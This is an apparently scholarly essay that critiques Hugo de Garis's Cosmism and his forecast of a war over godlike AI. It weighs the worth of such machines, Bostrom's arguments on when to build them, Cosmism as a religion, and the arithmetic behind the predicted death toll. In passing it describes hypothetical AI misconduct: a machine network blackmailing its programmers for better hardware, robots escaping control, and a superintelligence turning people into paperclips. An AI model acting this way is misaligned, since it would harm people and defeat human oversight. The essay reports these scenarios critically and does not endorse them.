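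An artilect's size doesn't make it more important than a person, because both are tiny compared with the universe. Even an artilect made from the whole asteroid belt would have only about a billionth of the Sun's mass, and de Garis counts a trillion trillion stars. If a small thing can be important because of what goes on inside it, a person can be important too.

Having large effects does not make something valuable. An exploding star affects its neighbourhood far more than any person does, and nobody thinks it is worth more than a person. So an artilect's power to travel through the cosmos and change it, which de Garis might cite, is not enough to make it matter. Its understanding is a better reason to value it. Many people believe it is good that somebody knows how the universe works, and that it would be better if somebody knew more. But if they are right, humans already have some of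 what would make artilects valuable, so human significance is greater than zero.

De Garis's answer to the Fermi paradox also undermines his conclusion. If the universe already contains countless artilect civilisations, many of them billions of years older than anything people could build, one more would add little. The artilects' music and physics would exist whether or not humanity contributed. A human decision would have the importance he gives it only if the universe had no other great minds.

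### Worth and computation

The exchange rates make sense only if a thing's value increases with the number of bits it processes. De Garis accepts that processing speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, and it doesn't automatically produce value either. Exascale supercomputers perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second. If each calculation counted as a single bit, one machine would be worth a hundred people, and switching it off would be as bad as killing that many. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. If it has as many connections per neuron, then by the same rule, one elephant would be worth about three people.

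Intelligence is a better measure than raw processing, but a very intelligent machine could still pursue a worthless goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defends the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole world, including people, into them.

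Häggström explains why such a clever machine probably wouldn't realise that its goal was silly. It would judge any other goal by the standard it already has, which is the number of paperclips produced. Changing its goal would almost never produce more paperclips, so it would keep the goal it had.

Häggström allows that greater intelligence would reliably lead to better goals if there were moral truths that hold for everyone, any sufficiently intelligent being could discover them, and knowing them compelled that being to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold but doesn't rule it out. A Cosmist who expects artilects to do something wonderful with the universe is relying on these conditions or something similar.

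### Never and not yet

De Garis says it would be a tragedy if humanity *never* built artilects. That gives nobody a reason to build them soon, since on a cosmic timescale delaying them is very different from never building them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked this out for a different kind of future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers how many people could live happily if humanity spread through the accessible universe. Each year of delay prevents an immense number of those lives. Bostrom still argues against advancing technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can affect the timing of colonisation only by years or decades. He calculates that a reduction of one percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent colonisation altogether is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

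If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of a century takes up only one ten-millionth of it. The delay is therefore worth accepting if it raises the chance of success by more than one in ten million.

Even a Cosmist who cares nothing about human beings has a great deal to lose from a bad attempt. The machines might kill everyone and then break down, turn out to have no experiences, or fill the galaxy with paperclips, and nobody would be left to try again. If the cosmos is what matters, Cosmists should be willing to wait centuries while people learn to build an artilect worth having.

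A Cosmist could object that a temporary ban may become permanent, or that civilisation may collapse before anyone lifts it. These are real risks, but a Cosmist would have to compare their probability with that of building artilects badly. The vast worth of artilects counts equally on both sides of that comparison, so it can't settle the question in favour of speed.

Bostrom (2026) has since made a case for moving faster, but Cosmists can't easily use it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine, and superintelligence might provide it. Bostrom's models account for improvements in safety, the tendency to value the near future more highly, and how much better life might become. In many of them, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting.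 The best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom's argument for haste is about what is good for people who already exist. In an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set aside the impersonal question of how to minimise existential risk, and warns that the paper leaves out other important considerations. His argument therefore depends on the value of the short human lives that count as negligible in the "big picture" argument.

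### Richer lives and human loyalty

The quality of life an artilect might have is a better argument for Cosmism than cosmic scale or processing speed. Most people think a human life is worth more than a mouse's, less because of size than because people can love, understand, plan and enjoy things that a mouse can't. A mind as far above us as we are above mice might have a life that was better in the same way.

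De Garis comes close to this argument when he writes about himself. He says that studying quantum mechanics has always given him joy. With ten per cent more intelligence, he thinks, he might appreciate the beauty of string theory, and with another ten per cent he might feel what Einstein felt on discovering a law of nature. This at least connects greater intelligence with something that makes a life go well, but it doesn't show that the improvement continues through 24 powers of ten.

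De Garis's own figures suggest another version of the argument that needs no superhuman experiences. If each of the 10¹⁸ simulated brains in his asteroid were a person living a million times faster than we do, the asteroid would contain as much human experience each second as 10²⁴ people. In the manuscript, he values one artilect at exactly that many humans. This version assumes that simulated brains would be conscious and have good lives. Anyone who grants both has a reason to value the asteroid very highly, but its value would come from an enormous number of ordinary human lives, the kind de Garis calls petty.

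Even so, humanity doesn't have to die for an artilect to be valuable. Häggström discusses a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. In that case the best use of matter would be "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for its weight. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so a machine that followed the theory strictly would take them apart. Bostrom proposes a compromise in which all of the accessible universe would become hedonium except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", which people could keep. Since there would be a hundred billion other galaxies, the preserve would take up about one part in a hundred billion of the total.

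On these terms, the Cosmists would be petty to insist on risking everything. Sparing only the Earth would mean giving up even less than sparing the galaxy. But the compromise works only if people can decide what the machines will do, and de Garis defines an artilect as beyond human control. A Cosmist who likes the compromise therefore has another reason to wait until somebody knows how to ensure that a machine would follow it.

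If there were no bargain and people had to choose between themselves and something better, the Terrans would choose humanity. They consider its survival "non-negotiable", and de Garis compares their attitude to that of someone who shoots a burglar to protect their family. Few people think parents do wrong when they save their own child before two strangers.

A Cosmist can answer that loyalty to a species is only a prejudice. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that being human doesn't by itself give a being's interests more weight. If he is right, it would be wrong to ignore an artilect's pain just because the artilect is made of silicon. In 2001 de Garis was trying to persuade Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics".

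But this answer is not enough for the Cosmist, because giving equal weight to everyone's interests does not make it acceptable to kill people and replace them with happier ones. Nobody thinks it is acceptable to kill a couple so that a more cheerful couple can have their house. An artilect that already existed could have a strong claim not to be destroyed, but an unbuilt one has no such claim to weigh against the lives of people who would die so that it could exist.

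De Garis suggests thinking of the artilect as a child. He reasons that his old self would vanish if he enlarged himself into an asteroid-sized mind, so he might as well build the artilect from scratch. Parents do sometimes die for their children, but that doesn't entitle them to sacrifice their neighbours. His 2008 account of the Terran arguments includes this objection, that the Cosmists are "supremely selfish" because they would gamble with the lives of Terrans as well as their own. He gives no Cosmist answer, and the objection holds even if an artilect would be worth everything he says.

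### The urge to build

The "human striving" argument is that people are too curious and restless not to build artilects. It does not address questions of worth. De Garis argues that evolution favoured curiosity because apes and humans who explored learned faster and survived more often. He says the same curiosity led people to cross continents and oceans and go to the Moon. He expects a peaceful, prosperous world with a common language and a single government to suffer from "global ennui", and he pictures a Terran victory leaving "bored and frustrated people twiddling their thumbs".

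A drive can explain what people do without making it right. Evolution also gave people a desire for revenge, which every society tries to restrain. Boredom is a real misfortune, but it would be hard to justify risking billions of lives to relieve it, especially when people could explore the galaxy or try to cure ageing instead.

De Garis's account of curiosity also gives a reason for caution. He admits that exploring wasn't always good for the explorer, since some "poor chump" had to be the first to discover that arsenic is poisonous. Curiosity still helped the group, because the neighbours learned from that death. But a group can learn from a fatal mistake only if some of its members survive, and if artilects exterminated humanity, nobody would.

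In the 2008 paper, de Garis makes the stronger claim that building artilects is inevitable "because we will choose to do it". But people sometimes choose not to do things they could do. Scientists have cloned sheep, dogs and monkeys, but many countries forbid human cloning and nobody is known to have done it. Artilects would be harder to prevent, because they would bring their makers far more money and military power than a cloned child would, but that has no bearing on whether they would be worth the lives they might cost. De Garis seems to believe that people have a choice, since he wrote the book so that humanity could stop the Cosmists if it wanted to.

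## Cosmism as a religion for scientists

De Garis expected religious feeling to be among the Cosmists' strongest motives, and it was one of his own. A person with this feeling could want an artilect built even if they rejected every estimate of its worth. On the first page of the manuscript, he says that the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with religious awe, and that this keeps him working despite the possible consequences.

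De Garis calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion", one that would give scientists awe, a collective purpose and gods without requiring them to believe anything that science contradicts. He adds that it could also appeal to people who aren't scientists.

### From disbelief to a god that people could build

De Garis is contemptuous of beliefs in souls, virgin births, resurrections and a world created in 4004 BC, which he regards as prescientific superstitions. But he thinks they come from a real need. He has read that there are between 5,000 and 10,000 cultures on Earth and that virtually all of them invented gods, which makes religion nearly as universal as the taboo on incest. He takes the number of gods as evidence of this need, but not as evidence that any of them exists, because they contradict one another.

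His own need grew as he aged. He was in his fifties when he wrote the chapter, and many of his friends were in their sixties and had begun to die. His second wife had died of lung cancer about a year earlier, at 62. He read about why cells age, and everyday concerns came to seem petty. He understood why some men become monks, though he thought they wasted their lives on fictions.

Astronomy was the closest de Garis came to religious experience. He stared at photographs of galaxies and wished for holograms that would fill his living room. He imagines a viewer who calls up the Andromeda galaxy and zooms in on one star, then on a blue planet that turns out to be the Earth (an error, since the Earth is in the Milky Way). The zoom continues through a couple having a picnic, the man's skin and his DNA, and stops at a quark. De Garis calls the feeling such images produce "space consciousness", an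 overwhelming sense of how large the universe is and how little human affairs matter in it. He expected this feeling to affect the public more than the first photographs of the Earth from the Moon missions had.

De Garis moves from awe to artilects by thinking about death. He argues that ageing is a program in our DNA, since bacteria and cancer cells can divide indefinitely, and that biologists could probably rewrite it within a century. He reasons that if he could make himself immortal, he might as well make himself more intelligent too, and then become a god. Since that god would no longer be him, he decides to build it separately. The artilect is therefore "a kind of god to me, of a type that I can believe in". Unlike other gods, which people have to take on trust, this is one that engineers could make. He says he was deeply moved on the day the idea came to him.

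Cosmism is compatible with science in a more limited way than de Garis suggests. Physics may permit an artilect to exist, but no experiment could show that it would deserve worship. Whether it would is a value judgement, as it is in the older religions. Cosmism also depends on a forecast. A scientist should be ready to abandon a forecast when the evidence contradicts it, but people find this harder once they have devoted their lives to it.

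Cosmism also offers little comfort. De Garis starts from the deaths of people close to him, but the immortal artilect he hopes for would be a different being, with no reason to remember him or his wife. He does say that he wants to leave a mark after his death, and that an artilect would be "a magnificent pyramid". But such a monument would mainly console de Garis himself, and he did not expect to live to see it built.

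Awe at the size of the universe does not by itself lead to Cosmism. De Garis already got it from books, and he says better pictures would give him more of it. Someone who feels small beside the universe might take up astronomy, join a church or simply feel happier. To become a Cosmist, that person must also believe that humans should respond to their smallness by building something greater than themselves.

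### What the religion has and what it lacks

Cosmism has an object of worship, a purpose for its followers' lives and a grave sin, preventing a god from being born. Its founder, de Garis, hopes to be "the dream's prophet". He also expects fanatics. He writes that people will channel their daily frustrations into hatred of the Terrans, as Catholics and Protestants once channeled theirs into hatred of each other. His main model for the energy of a new faith is early Islam, which gave the Arabs a common purpose and carried them across north Africa and into Spain. He thinks the vision would survive even the extermination of every living Cosmist, because later generations would take it up again.

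De Garis also describes no services, festivals or prayers, although other people later founded churches devoted to AI. He compares an artilect trying to talk to a human with a human trying to talk to a rock, which implies that prayer would be useless. The closest the manuscript comes to a congregation is his suggestion that Cosmists who move to an asteroid to build artilects in secret might pose as a religious order that mines for a living.

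De Garis gives no moral code either. He leaves "artilect ethics" to the philosophers and doesn't say how Cosmists should behave towards one another or towards people who never asked to take part.

De Garis briefly discusses personal salvation. He thinks that scanning a brain into a computer would make its owner immortal, and that many people would choose it for that reason alone, but that the human part would become negligible as the machine grew. He doesn't promise that artilects would treat believers any better than unbelievers, and the Cosmists who built the first ones would be "risking their own necks".

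Some scholars would call Cosmism a religion because it asks for total devotion to something supreme, and others would not because nobody practises it together. De Garis uses Islam and Christianity as evidence that Cosmism could move millions of people, but those religions spread with the help of shared worship, rules for family life and the promise of paradise. Cosmism offers none of these things, which matters more for his forecast than for whether it counts as a religion. It might inspire a few hundred engineers and still never become a mass faith.

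Cosmism has no moral code, so a Cosmist who proposed sacrificing a city for the sake of an artilect would break no Cosmist rule. Older religions have inspired massacres, but they also contain commandments against killing, which believers can quote to one another.

### Destiny, tragedy and duty

If Cosmism had a first commandment, it would presumably be to build artilects. It is surprisingly hard to find de Garis giving that command.

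De Garis more often writes of destiny. In the 2008 paper, he says Cosmists will see it as the "destiny of the human species" to be a stepping stone to a higher form of being. But a destiny is something that will happen or that somebody intended to happen, and nobody has to obey it. He also says that never building artilects would be a tragedy, but a tragedy can happen without anyone doing wrong, as when an earthquake destroys a town. He does accuse people of wrongdoing when he uses the word "deicide", but not building a god doesn't kill anyone.

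De Garis does use the word "duty", but in a question and in a prediction about other people's feelings. In his 1989 essay, he asked whether humanity might have a moral duty to start the next phase of evolution. In the manuscript's closing summary, he predicts that Cosmists "will feel that humanity has a duty to serve as the stepping stone" to the next dominant species.

De Garis describes his own moral duty as a duty to warn. He says that brain builders see what is coming decades before the public does, and that machine intelligence may grow slowly for years and then rise sharply. He therefore thinks they must speak early, even though people may accuse them of crying wolf. He didn't treat this duty as absolute. When a correspondent told him that too many horror stories might get AI research banned, he replied that he would watch public opinion and perhaps tone down his warnings.

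In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis comes closest to claiming a personal duty to build artilects. He feels "a terrible burden of responsibility" towards both human survival and the creation of artilects, because he is "part of the problem". That is a good reason to feel responsible towards human survival, since someone who helps to create a danger ought to warn the people it threatens, but it gives him no responsibility to create artilects.

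The two responsibilities also conflict. In the same essay he says that a true Cosmist would keep quiet and keep working, but he wants humanity to have the chance to stop artilects if it chooses. If humanity had a strict duty to build them, he would be helping it do wrong. He could answer that people may have a duty and still be entitled to decide for themselves, as voters are entitled to reject a law they ought to pass. But then a vote could override the duty, and a Terran majority that blocked artilects would be making a mistake without committing a crime.

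A stronger duty follows only if people must always prevent the greater of two tragedies, whatever they must sacrifice. Some moral philosophers accept roughly that premise, but de Garis doesn't state it, and a reader who already doubts his ranking of the two tragedies has no reason to assume it. The texts therefore support the claim that Cosmists would believe in a duty to build godlike machines, but they contain no argument that anyone has such a duty.

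### An apocalypse without salvation

Other writers besides de Garis have attached religious hopes to computers. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, by the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010), describes a genre of popular science that promises immortality through machines. The genre's main authors, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect people to "upload" their minds into computers and even to recreate the dead as accurate simulations. Geraci calls the genre "Apocalyptic AI" because it closely resembles ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He lists de Garis among its supporting authors.

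Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, reduce the modern pattern to four beliefs: mind and body are separate, and mind is the better part; people suffer because their biological minds learn slowly and then die; a glorious new world of computation will end this suffering; and people will enter that world by uploading themselves. De Garis's views match some parts of this pattern much better than others.

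| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | De Garis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit minds and then fail | Human lives are short and human brains are puny |
| What will change it | God, following a fixed plan | Technology, advancing inevitably | Artilects, which people may be unable to stop themselves building |
| What comes next | A kingdom free of evil | A universe filled with thought | An "artilect era" |
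| Who enjoys it | The righteous, in glorified bodies | People with uploaded minds | Artilects, with humans ignored or dead |

Geraci cites de Garis's book for the claims that biological creatures can't match immortal machines, that the rise of such machines may be inherent in the laws of physics, and that their rise would be morally good. The 2001 manuscript also contains all three, at least as claims Cosmists would make. But Geraci also cites de Garis in support of uploading, and names only the engineer Kevin Warwick and the chess master and AI author David Levy as partial exceptions. De Garis belongs with them, because he thought uploading was possible but didn't offer it as a rescue.

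His war makes the comparison more awkward. De Garis kept the violence of the ancient apocalypses, which Moravec and Kurzweil left out. But in Revelation the final battle is between good and evil, and the faithful know which side will win and what they will receive. De Garis's war is between two groups of humans, each with arguments he finds powerful, and the winners may get a machine that kills them. The ancient writers were consoling people who suffered, while de Garis says he lies awake at night.

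Geraci argues that these beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture, and don't merely resemble them. That is plausible for a genre so concentrated in the West, but resemblance alone can't establish it. Fear of death and impatience with the body are common enough to produce similar stories independently, and de Garis himself traces his feelings to bereavement and astronomy. The likeness doesn't make the forecasts false either. Geraci's aim is instead to open the religious claims in such books to public debate. He credits the authors with honesty about their spiritual aims, and de Garis plainly deserves that credit.

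Geraci's best evidence that culture makes a difference comes from Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. In 1928 some people offered prayers to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, although Geraci reads him as meaning that everything does. In this tradition, a robot can be sacred without being superior to people or needing to replace them. De Garis spent eight years building artificial brains in Japan, but Cosmism shows no sign of this idea.

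In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Syed Mustafa Ali (2019) objects that Geraci leaves out race. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks who "we" are, since the people who promote Apocalyptic AI are overwhelmingly white, male and Western. He also thinks Geraci neglects the role of hostility to Islam in Christian visions of the end of the world. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure, and Columbus held views derived from Joachim's.

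Ali also suggests that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance while other people are challenging it. He calls that situation "White Crisis" and points out that white writers have repeatedly announced the doom of their civilisation since the early twentieth century.

The narrower criticism improves the reading of de Garis. A purely Jewish and Christian pattern has no place for the Muslim conquests, which he takes as his model of religious energy, or the Crusades, which he uses as an example of religious war. He also ranks peoples. He uses a slur for the Japanese and calls Africa "the poorest and most backward continent", so it is reasonable to ask whether his ranking of species owes something to older rankings of races.

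The larger thesis fits de Garis badly. The danger he describes comes from machines, and his two camps differ in belief, not race. He expected China to overtake the United States and did not treat this as the end of civilisation. More generally, the fact that mostly white men issue a warning doesn't show what purpose the warning serves or whether it is true.

Ali's article appeared in the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced. In their introduction, they called the article a "powerful remonstrance", said it revealed the vital importance of critical race theory to their field, and did not try to rebut it.

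### From Cosmism to a creator

In the 2001 manuscript, artilects are gods of the future. In *From cosmism to deism*, de Garis (2011) argued that an artilect may also have made our universe. The essay first appeared on Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, on 18 January 2011.

Deism is the belief that some intelligence designed and created the universe. De Garis distinguishes it from theism, the belief that the creator also cares about individual people. He finds theism ridiculous. He writes that wars, purges and genocides killed 200 to 300 million people in the twentieth century, many of whom believed a god was looking after them. He adds that humans have existed for only about a thousandth of one per cent of the universe's history, which is odd if the universe was made for them.

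De Garis bases his case for deism on artilects, which he thinks humanity will probably build this century. The physicist Alan Guth has already worked out a mathematical model for creating a "baby universe", so de Garis reasons that artilects might be able to create real ones. Our universe is 13.7 billion years old and the Sun only about 5 billion, so intelligent life around older stars may have built artilects long ago, and these may have made universes of their own. An artilect in another universe may therefore have made ours. De Garis concludes that the rise of Cosmism makes a deity "far more plausible, if not inevitable".

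The older stars don't support de Garis's argument, because artilects that evolved inside our universe could have made other universes but not ours. Their existence would show at most that one universe can give rise to another.

That could still support the conclusion if universes reproduced often enough. Suppose each universe leads to an average of *m* artificial ones. If *m* is 0.01, a hundred natural universes produce about one artificial universe, so roughly one universe in a hundred has a designer. If *m* is 1 or more, artificial universes multiply without limit and nearly all universes have designers. We could treat these proportions as the chance that our universe has a designer, provided that artificial universes contain about as many observers as natural ones.

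So the argument depends on *m*, and we would learn little about *m* by building an artilect. Doing so would show that intelligent life can produce artilects, but not that artilects can make universes or would want to. Guth's work is less encouraging than de Garis implies. In 1987 Guth and the physicist Edward Farhi found that, under the classical theory of gravity, a universe made in a laboratory would have to begin from a singularity, a point of infinite density that nobody knows how to make. Physicists have since explored whether quantum effects could remove this requirement. The success of an artilect project should make a rational person slightly more open to deism, but the popularity of an ideology that favours the project should make no difference.

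In support, de Garis also argues that the constants of physics seem finely tuned to allow matter and life, and that the laws of physics are so mathematical that a mathematician might have designed them. He acknowledges two rival explanations of the tuning. There may be a vast number of universes with different laws, and we could only live in one that permits life, or a final theory may show that only one set of laws is possible.

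An artilect is a particularly poor explanation of fine-tuning. Unlike the God of traditional religion, it needs a universe to exist in. Its builders, or their remote predecessors, must have evolved in a universe that already permitted life, and that universe would need explaining as much as ours does. De Garis admits that the origin of the first deity would remain a mystery, but he doesn't notice that the origin of the first life-permitting universe would too.

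The biologist Richard Dawkins objects that any designer of the universe would be at least as complex as the universe, so positing one explains nothing. De Garis replies that physicists were delighted to find atoms beneath molecules and quarks beneath nucleons, and should welcome another layer here too. He proposes a science of "hyper-physics" to study the branching tree of universes. But physicists accepted each layer of matter because experiments gave them evidence of it. De Garis answers "How indeed?" to his own question of how people could ever learn about universes with different laws.

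De Garis had already speculated in the manuscript, before 2011, that our universe might be "the toy of an advanced artilect", and had asked "how could one ever verify such an idea?" He suggested that signs of the maker might appear when the universe collapsed, in about 100 billion years. In the 2011 essay he was more confident and wanted scientists to take the possibility seriously, though he had no better way of testing it.

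A creator of this kind would give Cosmism a god that already exists, which it had lacked. This god would offer no comfort, since de Garis rejects the idea of a god who looks after people, but it might make "destiny" literal. In the manuscript he imagines super-artilects who believe that the laws of physics were designed to allow the creation of artilects, and that this was the purpose of the universe. If they were right, humanity would have been made to build artilects.

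Even so, people would not be obliged to build artilects. A child whose parents had them to keep the family farm going does nothing wrong by becoming a dentist. *When men fabricate new gods, will those gods invent new universes?*, a commentary on the essay in The American Culture, says that gods made by humans would probably ignore their creators' wishes. De Garis agrees and doesn't blame them. If artilects may disregard what their makers wanted, people may disregard what their own makers wanted too.

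## How the disagreement is supposed to end in a war that kills billions

De Garis expected many people to fear the machines that fill Cosmists with awe. He thought the two groups would argue for decades, and that late in this century one would try to exterminate the other.

### From household robots to war

The 2001 manuscript gives the longer account of how this would happen. De Garis begins with popular products such as household robots. Families replace their robots every few years and notice that each model understands them better than the last. After enough improvements, they ask, "Just how smart will they let these machines get?" Priests and local politicians take up the question, and national politicians follow once it is popular. Terran extremists sabotage the companies that make artificial brains and murder some of their chiefs, and leading researchers get bodyguards.

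De Garis expects most people to accept the machines grudgingly until there is an accident, which he thinks will happen sooner or later once machines are clever enough to do something really wrong. A household robot might poison its owners' drinks, or soldier robots might escape control. A network of machines might blackmail its programmers into giving it better hardware. The public would then demand a limit on machine intelligence, and the United Nations would try to impose one. Countries that depend on the industry would resist. De Garis's example is Japan, which might be unable to afford to stop while Korea or China carried on. But he thinks further accidents, and perhaps economic embargoes, would eventually make every government agree to the limit.

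The ban drives the remaining Cosmists underground and finally to a secret colony on an asteroid. When the Terrans find out what the colonists are building, they threaten to destroy the colony. The colonists threaten Earth in return with a new weapon, such as an artificial plague that attacks human brains. De Garis allows that either side could win the war that follows. He thinks that if the Terrans won, the cycle might repeat with later generations until the Cosmists succeeded.

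In de Garis's 2008 paper, which leaves out the accident, the ban and the asteroid, political parties form, the debate turns violent, and the Terrans seize control of a world government and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists expected this and are armed, so the purge becomes a war.

These are quite different wars. In the manuscript, a few hundred colonists could kill billions even if nobody on Earth sympathised with them, so the bitter division of humanity hardly matters. The division matters a great deal in the 2008 version, but that version depends on a world government, and the manuscript's glossary predicts that a world government will "banish major wars from the planet". De Garis says the details are speculative and don't matter much, because many routes lead to the same result. That is believable only if something the routes share pushes people towards war.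 The best candidate is the Terrans' reason for attacking early.

### The Terran case

De Garis says part of him is Terran, and he argues the Terran side with feeling. The Terrans' main argument is survival. They reason like the leader of a powerful country who kills a few thousand of a foreign dictator's soldiers now because many more people would die if the dictator had time to arm. They can't believe that anyone would risk the extinction of a species that has been to the Moon and composes symphonies.

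The risk that a project will kill everyone is a good reason to forbid it, but a weaker reason to kill the people who want it, since a government could first try closing their laboratories.

De Garis calls the Terrans' fear of difference a more irrational argument, though a strong one. He thinks humans evolved to fear anything suddenly unfamiliar, because it might be a snake or a hostile stranger. If several billion people fear clever machines, a ban would improve their lives whether or not the fear is well founded. But de Garis also suspects that this instinct plays a part in racism, and nobody should expel a minority because the neighbours find it alarming. The fear helps justify a ban only when there is evidence that the machines are dangerous, and then it adds little to the argument from survival.

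The complaint that Cosmists gamble with other people's lives is better, because even if the risk is small, the Terrans never agreed to it. De Garis's Terrans extend the complaint to outer space, since artilects built near a distant star could still come back. They would forbid the research everywhere, spy on every colony, and imprison for life or execute anyone who exceeded the legal limit on machine intelligence. But if the Terrans started a war, the same complaint would apply to them, because many of the dead would have agreed to neither the artilects nor the war.

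### Why the Terrans would strike first

De Garis gives the Terrans at least an even chance against the Cosmists, who are only human, but no chance against artilects. The Terrans therefore have to attack before artilects exist. This would be a preventive war, which one side starts because it expects to be weaker later.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how such wars can be rational. War destroys things both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning it, and each loses 20 points from the fighting itself. War is then worth an average of 50 − 20 = 30 points to each side, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30.

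Now suppose the Cosmists will have artilects next year and will be certain to win. They could then demand all 100 points, because the Terrans would only lose another 20 by resisting. The Cosmists may promise today to leave the Terrans 40 points, but next year they will have no reason to keep the promise. The Terrans can expect 30 points from fighting now and nothing from waiting, so they attack. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when neither side misunderstands the other.

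Artilects make the problem worse than it is between ordinary countries. Even Cosmists who sincerely meant to protect the Terrans couldn't guarantee it, because the artilects would be beyond their control.

But by the same reasoning, the Terrans would hold back if each side lost 60 points in the fighting instead of 20, because attacking would then be worth −10 and waiting would be better. So the deadlier de Garis's war would be, the less reason anyone would have to start it. After 1945 some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal, but no American government did so.

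De Garis's Cosmists read the Terrans' arguments and prepare for the attack. That ought to discourage the Terrans, since purging unarmed people is much easier than fighting a war. In the manuscript, however, the colonists keep their weapon secret until the Terrans discover what the colony is for, and a weapon can't deter people who don't know about it. Fearon's other main explanation of war is that each side hides its strength, so the two disagree about who would win. De Garis contradicts himself about which side would have the better weapons. In the war chapter, the colonists have a better weapon than anything on Earth, but in a later answer to a question, the billions of people on Earth invent better weapons and hunt the colonists down.

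The two sides could also avoid the commitment problem by agreeing that nobody will build artilects, so that neither has to trust the other's promises about what happens afterwards. Such an agreement would need inspectors who can detect cheating in time to stop it. *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) proposed an anti-proliferation treaty of this general kind. De Garis objects that governments could hardly police a ban if people could build artilects in their basements, and that democracies would have to become more like police states to try. Later in the same chapter, though, he says that isolated individuals probably won't have the equipment, which is why his Cosmists need an organisation.

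Companies currently train the leading AI systems in enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a basement laboratory. This makes a treaty more practical than de Garis supposed, though the advantage may shrink as methods improve and a given ability needs fewer chips. He lists eight ways humanity might escape catastrophe and finds none likely enough to rely on. They include a quick massacre of the Cosmists and a rescue by alien super-artilects, but not a ban that inspectors enforce successfully.

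### How great the risk would have to be

De Garis's Terrans consider the deaths of "a few million Cosmists" a small loss compared with the billions of people they would save. Suppose that killing 5 million Cosmists would certainly remove a risk of extinction for 8 billion people. The killing would save lives on average if that risk were greater than 5 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.06 per cent.

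If the attack instead started a war that killed 4 billion people, it would save lives only if the risk *p* that artilects exterminate humanity were above 50 per cent. Even that assumes a Terran victory. If the Terrans had an even chance of losing, there would be a 50 per cent chance that the 4 billion survivors would face artilects anyway. Expected deaths would then be 4 + 2*p* billion with the war and 8*p* billion without it, so the war would save lives only if *p* were more than two thirds.

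The Terrans can't consistently claim a risk that high, since they also argue that nobody can calculate it. De Garis told one correspondent that the chance of extermination "may be remote". He sees the irony that a war fought to avoid annihilation would come close to annihilating humanity, but he doesn't treat it as a reason the Terrans might refuse to fight.

The Terrans could lower their threshold by counting future generations. If 10¹⁴ people would otherwise live over the next million years, and the survivors of a victorious war could rebuild, then killing 4 billion people, half of humanity, would be worthwhile to prevent even a one-in-25,000 risk of extinction. Much the same reasoning would lead a literal-minded Cosmist to accept extinction for a small chance of an artilect.

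All these sums count killing someone as no worse than failing to save them. Most people think killing is worse, but make an exception for self-defence. De Garis relies on that exception when he compares the Cosmists to a burglar, but his burglar has already started killing the family. Many Cosmists would have done nothing except hold an opinion, and police could arrest the ones who were building artilects. Self-defence would justify attacking a laboratory about to switch on an uncontrollable machine, if nothing milder would stop it, but not a worldwide purge.

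### The gigadeath figure

De Garis gets his estimate of billions of deaths from a graph of the death tolls of three past wars: the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). He extends the line to the late twenty-first century and reads off "billions".

He doesn't show the arithmetic, but it's easy to reconstruct. Between about 1810 and 1945, the death toll of a major war rose from 1 million to roughly 75 million, doubling every 22 years. At that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill 7.7 billion people.

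The answer depends heavily on the starting figures. Historians commonly estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed 3.5 to 6 million people, including civilians. De Garis also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people by most estimates.

| Earlier war | Deaths in the Second World War | Projected deaths in 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million | 50 million | 3.3 billion |
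| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million | 75 million | 7.7 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million | 100 million | 14 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million | 75 million | 1.4 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million | 75 million | 0.8 billion |

One of these results is larger than the highest world population the United Nations expects. Extrapolating the share of humanity killed, to allow for population growth, still gives an impossible result. The Napoleonic Wars killed about 0.1 per cent of humanity by de Garis's figure, and the Second World War killed about 3 per cent. If that share kept growing at the same rate, a war in 2090 would kill about 130 per cent of the world's population.

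De Garis also chose exceptionally large wars. The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 killed around 3 million people, whereas his trend would predict more than 90 million. He could exclude it as not a major war, but a trend that counts only wars with record death tolls can never go down.

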